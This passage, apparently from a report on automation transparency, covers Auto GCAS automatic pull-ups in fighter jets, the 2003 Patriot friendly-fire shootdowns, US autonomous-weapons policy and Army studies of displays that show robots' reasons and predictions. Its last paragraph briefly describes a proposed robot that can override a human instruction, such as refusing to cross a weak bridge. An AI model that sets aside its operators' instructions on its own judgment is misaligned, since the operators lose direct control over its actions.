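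The system also has an intent cue, which shows the pilot that the system is about to take over. Two chevrons on the head-up display, the transparent screen through which the pilot looks ahead, move toward each other as the jet approaches a possible collision. The chevrons don't show why the system is about to act, but a pilot can read them without looking down.

An unconscious pilot can't see the chevrons or predict the pull-up. Predictability helps that pilot indirectly, because being able to predict the system while conscious gave them a reason to leave it on.

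A predictable pull-up may also help pilots as they regain consciousness. In 2016 an F-16 student from an allied country passed out during a training manoeuvre in Arizona. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and began to pull up, and the student added to the pull as he came round. On Lion Air flight 610, by contrast, the crew and the automatic trim software, MCAS, moved the stabiliser in opposite directions more than 20 times.

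### What pilots said about it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed 15 experimental test pilots and interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes. The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned the chevrons, the familiar manoeuvre and the reliability they had seen in tests.

Koltai and colleagues, who report on the same research project, found that some of the trust came from the pilots' high opinion of the engineers and managers. Some pilots said this had made them trust the system before they flew it. The paper also describes a generational divide, with younger pilots more willing to accept automation. Some decision makers still believed that good pilots don't crash and so wouldn't need such a system.

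In a survey described by Niedober and colleagues, about two-thirds of the test pilots preferred a level of automation at which the computer does the whole job and then reports its actions to the human. This is close to Miller's displaced transparency, because the information comes after the action.

The interviews identify plausible reasons for trust but can't show how much each mattered. Nobody compared the system with an otherwise identical one that lacked chevrons or flew an unfamiliar manoeuvre. These pilots had also worked on Auto GCAS for a median of two and a half years, so they knew it far better than a pilot in an ordinary squadron would.

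For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the study's first year. They found that most had received the system well and trusted it appropriately, and that reports of lives saved strengthened that trust. Pilots also said that an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected.

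When something went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware. They may have been right, but with this habit they would keep trusting the software even if it were at fault. This study is also qualitative, and people who dislike a system may be less willing to talk about it at length.

Mark Ruddell, an Air Force Safety Center engineer, describes a similar change in attitudes. In *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022), he recalls that pilots used to object to a computer flying their aircraft, and later spoke of friends who would probably be alive if they had had the system. Ruddell had campaigned for the system himself, so he is not a neutral witness.

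### Aircraft and pilots saved

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. A November 2025 article in The Aviationist gives a 2022 total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. In 2022, Cremedas reported 11 F-16s and three F-22s saved, and quoted an Air Force official who said that 15 people were alive because of the system.

The totals differ partly because counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the automatic pull-up. Popular Science reports that the Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin disagreed about the three F-22s.

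| | Gulf of Mexico, 2016 | Alaska, 2020 | Pacific, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's problem | Disoriented, unaware of the descent | Disoriented in poor visibility | Looking for another aircraft in a practice dogfight |
| Altitude when the system acted | 1,540 feet | 13,520 feet | 4,520 feet |
| Response | Alert, then the pilot pulled up | Automatic pull-up | Automatic pull-up |
| Air Force Safety Center | Save | Save | Save |
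| Lockheed Martin | Not confirmed | Save | Not confirmed |

The Gulf of Mexico case is evidence for a warning rather than an automatic pull-up, because the pilot was conscious and recovered the aircraft. The Pacific case looks like stronger evidence for an automatic pull-up. The jet was pointing 42 degrees down at about 800 miles an hour and came within 1,730 feet of the water. Lockheed Martin said its figure followed guidance from another safety office in the Department of Defense, and that it lacked the F-22 data for its usual analysis.

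Air Combat Command reports that, in tests before the system entered service, it made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. Even if those tests were typical of real use, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560 pull-ups. According to *Air Force F-35s Are Getting Ground Collision Avoidance Tech 7 Years Early* (2019), early versions had data problems, and the successful tests came after engineers reworked the system between 2003 and 2010.

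Lyons and colleagues say that the system was designed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, so its developers did not expect it to prevent them all. The published totals include only successes, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them without also knowing how many pull-ups in service were unnecessary and how often the system acted too late or not at all.

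Other services found the record convincing enough to adopt similar systems. The US Marine Corps chose one for its older F/A-18 Hornets that warns the pilot first and pulls up only if the pilot does not respond. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes 64 test flights, including 16 to look for nuisance activations. One officer involved said the system "flew like the simulator", which means pilots can use a simulator to learn what to expect. The Navy planned to start installing it in early 2026.

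The Navy has acknowledged in budget documents that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). Aviation Week has since reported that the Navy will begin installing the system on the newer Super Hornets and on Growlers, their electronic warfare version.

### Pilots who fly lower because they feel safe

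Pilots can exploit a safety system that they can predict. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who believed Auto GCAS would always save them might fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool. The chevrons could make this easier, because they show how close the jet is to the point of no return. Lyons and colleagues raised this as a possibility, not a finding. In the field study, Ho and colleagues also found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly on operations.

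Supporters of Auto GCAS may have added to the temptation by the way they promoted it. Koltai and colleagues learned that supporters presented the system to pilots and decision makers as an improvement in both combat and safety, because combat systems often get funding ahead of safety systems.

A pilot who uses the chevrons to time a pull-up gives up some safety margin. Niedober and colleagues found that pilots pull up earlier when they are unsure of the situation, for example in turbulence or poor visibility. If they wait for the chevrons to meet, they rely entirely on the 1.5-second budget, which already has to cover the system's errors. In the illustration above, 1.5 seconds amounts to 150 metres of height.

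But riskier flying would have to become very common to cancel out the benefit. If the system prevents 98 of every 100 crashes, pilots would have to get into situations that would otherwise end in a crash 50 times as often for as many to die as without it. That assumes the system works equally well in the new situations, but the 98 per cent figure comes from crashes of pilots who weren't using it as a guide.

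Researchers could use flight-recorder data to test whether pilots now fly lower, which interviews can't settle. They could compare the lowest points of similar training dives before and after squadrons received the system, or with the chevrons switched on and off.

### An unusually narrow task

Auto GCAS has an easier task than most automation. The ground doesn't move, so engineers can map it in advance. Pilots almost never want to hit it, so an automatic pull-up rarely conflicts with what the pilot intends. One manoeuvre is suitable in nearly every case, and it takes only seconds. An AI system that flies a whole mission has to choose among many goals and manoeuvres, so pilots' trust in Auto GCAS is weak evidence of whether they would trust such a system.

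Avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, one of the team's specialists says that Auto GCAS has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that first received it. In 2017 the laboratory also flight-tested a version that avoids mid-air collisions, but it could not put that version into service because the jets lacked a suitable encrypted data link for exchanging their positions and speeds. Avoiding the ground doesn't require this exchange.

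The same task can be harder in a different aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates a system that NASA's Armstrong centre designed for light aircraft. The system prevented 98.5 per cent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. The researchers then ran it on recorded position data from more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours. It would have taken control unnecessarily on more than 30 per cent of those flights, especially near airports.

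That is roughly one affected flight for every 75 minutes of flying. Aircraft near an airport fly low and head towards the ground on purpose, so a system has to tell a normal approach from an accident. The researchers judged that this version needed more tuning. It would meet the third of the F-16's rules but fail the second.

Automatic pull-ups could help private pilots. In November 2026, a US safety committee warned that relying too much on autopilots and losing the habit of flying by hand can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). But a pilot whose aircraft pulled up needlessly on every third flight would soon want to turn the system off.

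## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An air defence system has a harder job than one that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground, because it has to identify what is flying towards it, and its operators may see only a symbol on a screen. The US Army's Patriot system uses ground radar and computers to find aircraft and missiles, then fires interceptor missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as enemy missiles, killing the Tornado's two crew members and the F/A-18's pilot.

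### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, draws on more than 35 years' experience with Army air defence systems in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He describes two firing modes for Patriot. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who does nothing permits the shot. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

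In either mode, the computer first classifies each object by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery sends this signal as a radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically and a missile does not answer.

Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it can more easily mistake one object for another. Hawley calls Patriot's software brittle because it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably, and says the automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence a decision. The Army told crews not to use this mode when it first fielded Patriot in 1984.

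That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic mode to shoot at Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Such engagements are too fast and complex for people to control step by step. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with the results that it came to trust the automatic mode more than it should have.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the British board of inquiry established:

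1. A Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar tracked the Tornado, which had just begun its descent.
2. The flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A symbol on the display showed one coming straight at the crew.
3. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

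The crew had followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command, which ran the war, reached the same conclusion and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The British board spread the responsibility more widely, naming eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

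The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The battery crew also had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. They could query the Tornado only in Mode 4, the encrypted form, and received no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power, a fault the cockpit might not have displayed. The Tornado's crew had procedures for flying with a failed transponder but did not know theirs had failed.

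### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. The following sequence combines Hawley's account with Central Command's findings, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004):

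1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile and concluded that it was the target.
3. The matching reports made the operators at all three sites more confident.
4. The tactical director, who was in charge of the engagement at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
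5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was available.

Neither account gives the time the operators had to decide, and the two differ on what the order meant. Hawley writes that the tactical director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what would follow. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Central Command, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits either version.

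The accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. According to the Post, the batteries mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference produced a track where there was no missile. The interceptor turned on its own seeker near the end of its flight to search for the missile, and the seeker detected the F/A-18 instead. Hawley led the Army's later work on operator vigilance, so he knew the case well, but he was writing 14 years after the event.

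An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who it believed had enough evidence to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and a product of hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why crews expected the system to be right

Some people in the Army had reason to expect such mistakes. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of crews who nearly shot down friendly aircraft after the automatic mode misclassified them. Similar incidents occurred in later operational tests. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against reliance on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the developers of the system and its training. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

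Errors of this kind also appeared during the war. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had accompanied a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft showed up on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. The Register (2004) quotes a witness to a near miss in which a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

The crews were taught little of this. After 1991 the Army gave operators less instruction and staffed its crews with less experienced people. The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but that its training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on false alarms. The Army's board criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. Trainees passed by following the procedure correctly, and a drill in which every missile symbol represents a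 missile teaches people that the symbol is always right. Players in Bansal and colleagues' production line game could learn when the machine failed only because they saw it fail.

Hawley's larger objection is to the supervisor's job itself. A supervisor has to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, then understand a complicated situation almost at once and intervene. The general who asked for Hawley's help in 2004 called this "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at such work. He argues that if they are also poorly trained, the system is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

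He had warned the Army and been ignored, so he has an interest in presenting the shootdowns as foreseeable. But he claims only that human factors researchers can predict what kinds of error will occur, not when or how many.

### How a rare error became a common target

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight definite successes and one probable success. It also noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days.

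Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but friendly aircraft made up two of the 11 targets it engaged, or 18 per cent. The other nine were all ballistic missiles. On these figures, Patriot engaged no real anti-radiation missiles in the war, only the Tornado that it had misidentified as one.

The same proportions limit what a missing IFF reply can show. The board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at roughly 4,000 to 1. If one friendly aircraft in 100 failed to reply, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be 40 friendly flights without a reply for every missile. An object that didn't reply would still be far more likely to be a friend. The flight path criteria would have to rule out 39 of those 40 flights just to make a missile as likely as a friend, and broad criteria rule out fewer.

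Mode 4's true failure rate is not public, but the board wrote that it had performed "very poorly" in Iraq and in many earlier training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. A US F-16 pilot also fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

### Whether an explanation would have helped

The Patriot crew in the Tornado incident had one minute, which left more time for an explanation than most of the emergencies in airliners and fighters. An airline pilot has five seconds to begin responding to a collision avoidance command, whereas the Patriot crew could have read a short explanation and still had most of the minute left.

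An explanation's content would have mattered more than the time it took to read. An accurate one might have been "Flight path matches an anti-radiation missile; no IFF reply." Both reasons were true, so a crew who checked them would have become more confident in the classification. Participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study faced a similar problem when the reason for a second-best medicine turned out to be valid. To doubt the classification, the crew needed to know that a descending aircraft could also meet the missile criteria and that the battery had not queried in Mode 1. A good display could have shown both facts, but they were true before the Tornado appeared, so a briefing could have covered them too.

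If Hawley is right about the interference, the computer could not have explained the error in the F/A-18 shootdown because it had not detected one. The tactical director more urgently needed to know what the system would do next. A message such as "Will fire when a launcher is ready" would have stated the consequence of the order. Similarly, "will not descend" might have helped the airline pilots who overlooked their autopilot's mode. The argument about the F/A-18 depends on Hawley's version of the order. If the command centre intended to fire, as the Post reports, the operators correctly predicted what the system would do and were wrong only about the target.

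### Failure patterns, transponders and radio links

Crews could have learned about the Tornado error from a short rule: a friendly aircraft that descends towards the battery without answering IFF can look like an anti-radiation missile. The crew could then have recognised the situation, but they still would not have known whether the object was an aircraft or a missile. Waiting could have killed them if it was a missile. They needed a quick way to find out, but their radio links were poor. The British board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

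Better links do not always help. In the F/A-18 incident, the second battery's report seemed to confirm the first. If each battery wrongly reports a missile in one case out of 100, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in only one case out of 10,000. If the same interference or software flaw misleads both, they can be wrong together in one case out of 100, and the second report adds nothing. Investigators have not publicly established a common cause, but operators who knew that two Patriot radars could share an error would have had less reason to treat agreement as proof.

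The British board's firmest conclusion about the Tornado was that a Mode 4 reply from its transponder would have prevented both the classification and the shot. It was more cautious about the other factors. Loading the Mode 1 codes would have reduced the risk, though a transponder without power might not have answered in that mode either. Equipment therefore mattered more than training in this case. But Mode 4 was known to be unreliable, and until that was fixed, crews needed to know that a missing reply proved little. Narrower classification criteria would have made their task easier, because the computer might never have shown the missile symbol.

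### What changed after the shootdowns

The fastest change came after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the crews' authority to engage anything on their own, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. The Air Force still held the authority in 2017.

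The U.S. Army (2004) reported changes to hardware, software and procedures, including satellite radio for battalion command centres. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the British inquiry called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training.

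Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. They therefore know in advance how the system can fail and can also get an explanation on request. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. But in 2017 he wrote that courses were not much longer than before, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. A course built around the errors of 2003 can also become another rote drill. In operational tests, similar errors still occurred, especially when crews faced unscripted situations they had not practised.

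He wants trainees to work through difficult cases to learn when to trust the system and when to examine it more closely. He wants to keep the automatic mode, because a crew that checked every track during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed.

Other air defence crews have since made similar mistakes. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024 after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Patriot also came under suspicion after a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait in 2026, but anonymous sources cited in New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* blamed a Kuwaiti fighter instead.

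### The US directive on autonomous weapons

In 2012, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, a general policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures, which the 2012 version linked to unintended engagements. It requires testing and training to ensure that weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions. It also requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

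That might have prevented the shootdowns, but only if testing covered the crews' predictions as well as the weapon. The Tornado met the criteria engineers had programmed, and in Hawley's account the batteries did what automatic mode is designed to do when a launcher becomes ready. An engineer could have anticipated both results, but the operators did not.

Hawley doubts that general requirements change much. He writes that systems such as Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice a person sitting at the console could be enough to satisfy it.

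On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, calls the memorandum a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions instead, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with those that act under an operator's supervision. A Patriot crew can switch its system between those two categories by changing mode. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appeared to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version probably still applies.

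## Army experiments with robots that display their plans

A missile symbol on a Patriot screen showed the crew how the computer had classified an object, but not what the classification did not take into account or what the system would do next. The US Army Research Laboratory and its university partners have tested displays that add such information, mostly in simulations where one person supervised a supply robot, a convoy or a group of unmanned vehicles. Many of the displays follow Jessie Chen's three levels: what the machine is doing, why, and what to expect.

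### Choosing between two plans

One research programme dealt with defending a base using unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Its planning software recommended "plays", which were templates for tasks such as scouting a route with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested a simplified version on college students, who directed the vehicles through 24 missions.

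Before each mission, the students kept track of the vehicles and read four messages, two of which were relevant to the decision. The software then recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or what the commander wanted.

Every student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plan, for example which boat would search which sector. The second added the software's reasons in a text box and in a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also marked what was uncertain by making wedges and vehicle icons transparent and adding lines such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

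The percentages below come from a review by Bhaskara (2017), *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*. The percentages for the simplest display are calculated from the increases the review reports, and the last column from the other two.

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Correct choices in eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
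| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

When the display showed only the plan, the students did little better than if they had accepted Plan A every time, which would have been right in five missions out of eight. Adding reasons to the display raised correct use of the advice by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12. Adding uncertainty raised correct rejection by another 14 points but correct use by only 2, which could be due to chance. The students followed wrong advice 45 per cent of the time with the simplest display and 19 per cent with the fullest.

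Adding information did not increase the students' workload, whether self-rated or objectively measured, and they took no longer to decide. They also trusted the software's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the simplest. Displaying the software's uncertainty was associated with both more trust and fewer mistakes, whereas Fernando and colleagues proposed reassuring operators when an AI system performs badly.

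### Why the reasons helped

These results are evidence that reasons can help operators. Mercado's students became better at telling right advice from wrong, whereas Marusich and colleagues' participants seemed to follow right and wrong predictions alike when they had an explanation.

The most likely cause is that they knew things the software had not considered. For example, the chart might show that the software chose the fastest boat because speed mattered most, while a message says that the commander wants the search to go unnoticed. A student who sees both can spot the mismatch without reworking the whole plan. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little other information to check the computer's reasons against.

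The experiment also gave the students good reason to look for errors, because Plan A was wrong in three out of eight missions. Operators tend to become complacent when a system is highly reliable. The reasons on the display were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, but in real operations one bad sensor could corrupt both the reasons and the recommendation.

Mercado and colleagues measured how long the students took but did not vary how much time they had. The experiment therefore shows that reasons can help people in a planning task without slowing them down, but it does not show that reasons help someone who has five seconds. Bhaskara listed time pressure among the questions that still needed research in 2017. Tatasciore and Loft studied it in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, again with people managing uninhabited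 vehicles. They started from evidence that time pressure can make people use automated advice less accurately, while transparency can make them use it more accurately.

The finding about speed has not held up well, even without a deadline. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar base defence task. All their displays included reasons, a fuller one added predictions, and the fullest also added uncertainty. People made the best decisions with the fullest display and reported no more workload, but they took longer, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), an overview of the Army's research. The fullest display included a 19-word note, nearly five seconds' reading, that the length of a search was uncertain and that the software assumed the missing man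 would be found quickly.

Unlike a bare reason, that note stated an assumption, so an operator who expected a long search would know that the plan might fail. But people may not enjoy reading such notes. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a report on the design and testing of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, found that usability seemed to fall when the display showed uncertainty, while performance rose.

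The overview also describes an experiment closer to air defence, in which Helldin and colleagues studied people who identified targets with an automated classifier. Information about sensor accuracy and the uncertainty of the result helped them identify more targets correctly, but it also slowed their decisions and increased their workload. That delay might have been acceptable for a Patriot crew with one minute but too long for a crew facing a missile at close range.

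### A supply robot's predictions

In the second programme, people monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. The robot made its own way to a rally point, choosing whether to move on, go round an obstacle or take cover. Its choices depended on the terrain, its remaining resources, the results of its earlier actions and the squad actions it had detected.

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, and Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, compared four versions of its display. Each version kept everything from the one before:

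- The basic version showed the robot's location, goal and resources, and what it had detected around it.
- The second added an icon for the main reason behind its action, such as saving time.
- The third added a prediction, with one, two or three red blocks for a low, moderate or severe use of resources.
- The fourth added uncertainty. One solid block and one faded block meant that low use was certain and moderate use was possible.

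Participants used all four versions while watching the surroundings for threats. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and the researchers asked what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next.

People predicted the robot's future state better with the third version than with either of the first two. They also understood its reasons better with the third than with the second. The differences accounted for about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding the icon for the reason had not measurably improved this understanding, but adding the prediction did. Someone who sees that a detour will use a lot of fuel but little time can perhaps work out that the robot is trying to save time, while an icon alone is easier to overlook or misread.

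Trust followed much the same pattern and was highest for the version that added predictions. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that also displaying uncertainty raised neither awareness nor trust any further. In the vehicle planning task, by contrast, displaying uncertainty helped people reject wrong plans. The people monitoring the squad robot had no plan to reject, so they could not act on a doubtful forecast.

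The main limit of these studies is that participants never had to stop or redirect the robot, so better answers during a pause do not prove that they would have intervened sooner. The 2016 and 2017 papers describe the same displays and the same pattern of results, so they may not be two independent findings.

The display also showed what the robot had detected the squad doing, so a soldier in the field could notice if the robot had misread them. Jalaeian and colleagues call for this kind of display in their design rules.

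### Five extra words that did harm

The convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues show that a good display is easy to spoil. Participants guided a line of manned and unmanned vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats, answering headquarters' questions, and ignoring messages meant for other units. A program called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a new route, which participants accepted or rejected.

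One group saw only that the program recommended a change. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw both the reason and the age of the report, shown as "Time of Report: 1 [h]".

In the first experiment, participants had information about the original route but not about the alternative. Those who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted wrong recommendations less often than those who saw no reason, and they did not reject more of the correct ones or have a higher workload. Participants who also saw the time of the report did about as badly as those who saw no reason.

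Reading time cannot explain this, because the extra words would take little more than a second to read. They were probably hard to interpret, and even a short message can take a long time to think through. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or got worse, and nothing on the display helped people decide which. The overview of the Army's research suggests that clearer information might have had a different effect.

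According to Bhaskara, participants gave the best-performing display, which showed the reason alone, lower usability scores than either of the others. They also trusted the program less with it than with the fullest version. The lower trust was appropriate, since it came with fewer wrong acceptances. Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft players made a similar misjudgement about usefulness when they preferred the partner whose decision tree had not made them faster.

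In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes and could compare them on their own, and reasons no longer helped overall. Participants who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than the others when the display showed reasons, but not when it showed none. Reasons may be most useful to people who have something to check them against but can't easily work out the answer alone, as was the case for Mercado's students and the participants in Wright's first experiment.

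Wright's group had earlier found that predictions could do harm. Participants planned a route for a simulated infantry team with a robot. They used less fuel when the display gave reasons than when it gave only basic information, but fuel use rose again when a chart showed the predicted effect of each choice on the total. Predictions had helped people understand the supply robot, so their effect depends on the task or on how the display presents predictions.

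### Predictions without reasons

Chen and her colleagues suggested in 2014 that an operator short of time might need only the first and third levels, which show what the machine proposes to do and the likely result. This version of the display, which would leave out the reasons, matters most when people have seconds to act, but Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested it.

Because of how the experiments are usually designed, it is hard to tell from existing results whether a prediction helps without a reason. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that all of them compared less information with more, each level adding to the last. The squad robot's displays followed this design, so the third contained the reason as well as the prediction. The prediction alone may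 account for the results with that display, or people may have needed the reason to make sense of the prediction. Testing a display with the red blocks but no icon for the reason would help to show which is true.

Some other experiments in the review support showing what comes next. In a search task with drone aircraft, people had better awareness when the display showed changes to the flight path. The review also found some evidence that people began evasive manoeuvres sooner with a more transparent display, which matters in an emergency.

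But a prediction helps only if it gives people information they don't already have. In another experiment, people watched a small robot follow a track and put it back on the track when it strayed. The robot announced what it had detected and what it was doing, for instance that it was turning because there was an obstacle. In one version, it also said that it was turning to avoid a collision. This did not improve people's awareness, perhaps because anyone could have guessed the purpose of the turn.

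### What the reviews found

Wickens and colleagues' review of 15 studies, which the National Academies committee cites, favoured transparency. Van de Merwe's review of 17 studies also found a generally favourable trend. Two of those 17 studies reported a higher workload, and the others that reported workload results found no change or a reduction.

Rajabiyazdi reached a more cautious conclusion in a meta-analysis that pooled the results of ten studies. It could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because some displays may help while others do harm, as happened in the convoy experiments, and averaging them can hide both effects.

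The studies are also better evidence about novices than about trained operators. Of the 17 studies in van de Merwe's review, which had between 10 and 176 participants, nine had a military setting, but 12 did not use experts in the field concerned. A student who has just learned what a symbol means may get more from a written reason than a sergeant who has worked with the system for two years. But the sergeant may be better able to spot a bad reason, so experience could make written reasons more or less useful.

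Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments are a useful exception because licensed nuclear plant operators benefited from an explanation during their work. The operators had better awareness when the automation reported which equipment had failed and why than when it reported only its actions or gave no spoken report. They also responded faster to faults when the display showed automatic activity next to the components concerned.

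The same researchers then tested software that ran the whole plant through a cold start. They gave the operators separate displays of the software's current step, past actions and planned actions. This time, the operators' awareness did not improve, and they noticed fewer deviations in the plant's processes. They may have been watching the software's displays instead of the plant. If so, where the information appeared mattered as much as its content, which supports Endsley's advice to build transparency into the interface that operators already use.

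### Explaining a surprise afterwards

A robot can display its next action to prevent surprises, or it can explain an unexpected action afterwards, which is closer to how people usually repair a misunderstanding. The National Academies committee cites research in which robots' explanations increased trust, including in emergencies. The size of the increase depended partly on the robot's physical form and on social gestures such as a promise to correct the error.

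More trust is a good result only if the robot is trustworthy. A soldier whose robot drove into a ditch might trust it again after hearing a fluent account of a sensor fault, yet be no better at telling when it will fail again. To find out whether an explanation does more than restore trust, researchers would have to ask the soldier to predict what the robot will do next time.

Joseph Lyons, who later surveyed test pilots about automatic pull-ups, argued in 2013 for preparing people in advance for surprising behaviour. His example, as Bhaskara describes it, is a robot that can override a human instruction. The operator should know that this can happen and understand when and why. A robot that refuses to cross a weak bridge would then be following a rule the operator had already learned. This is an example of Miller's displaced transparency.

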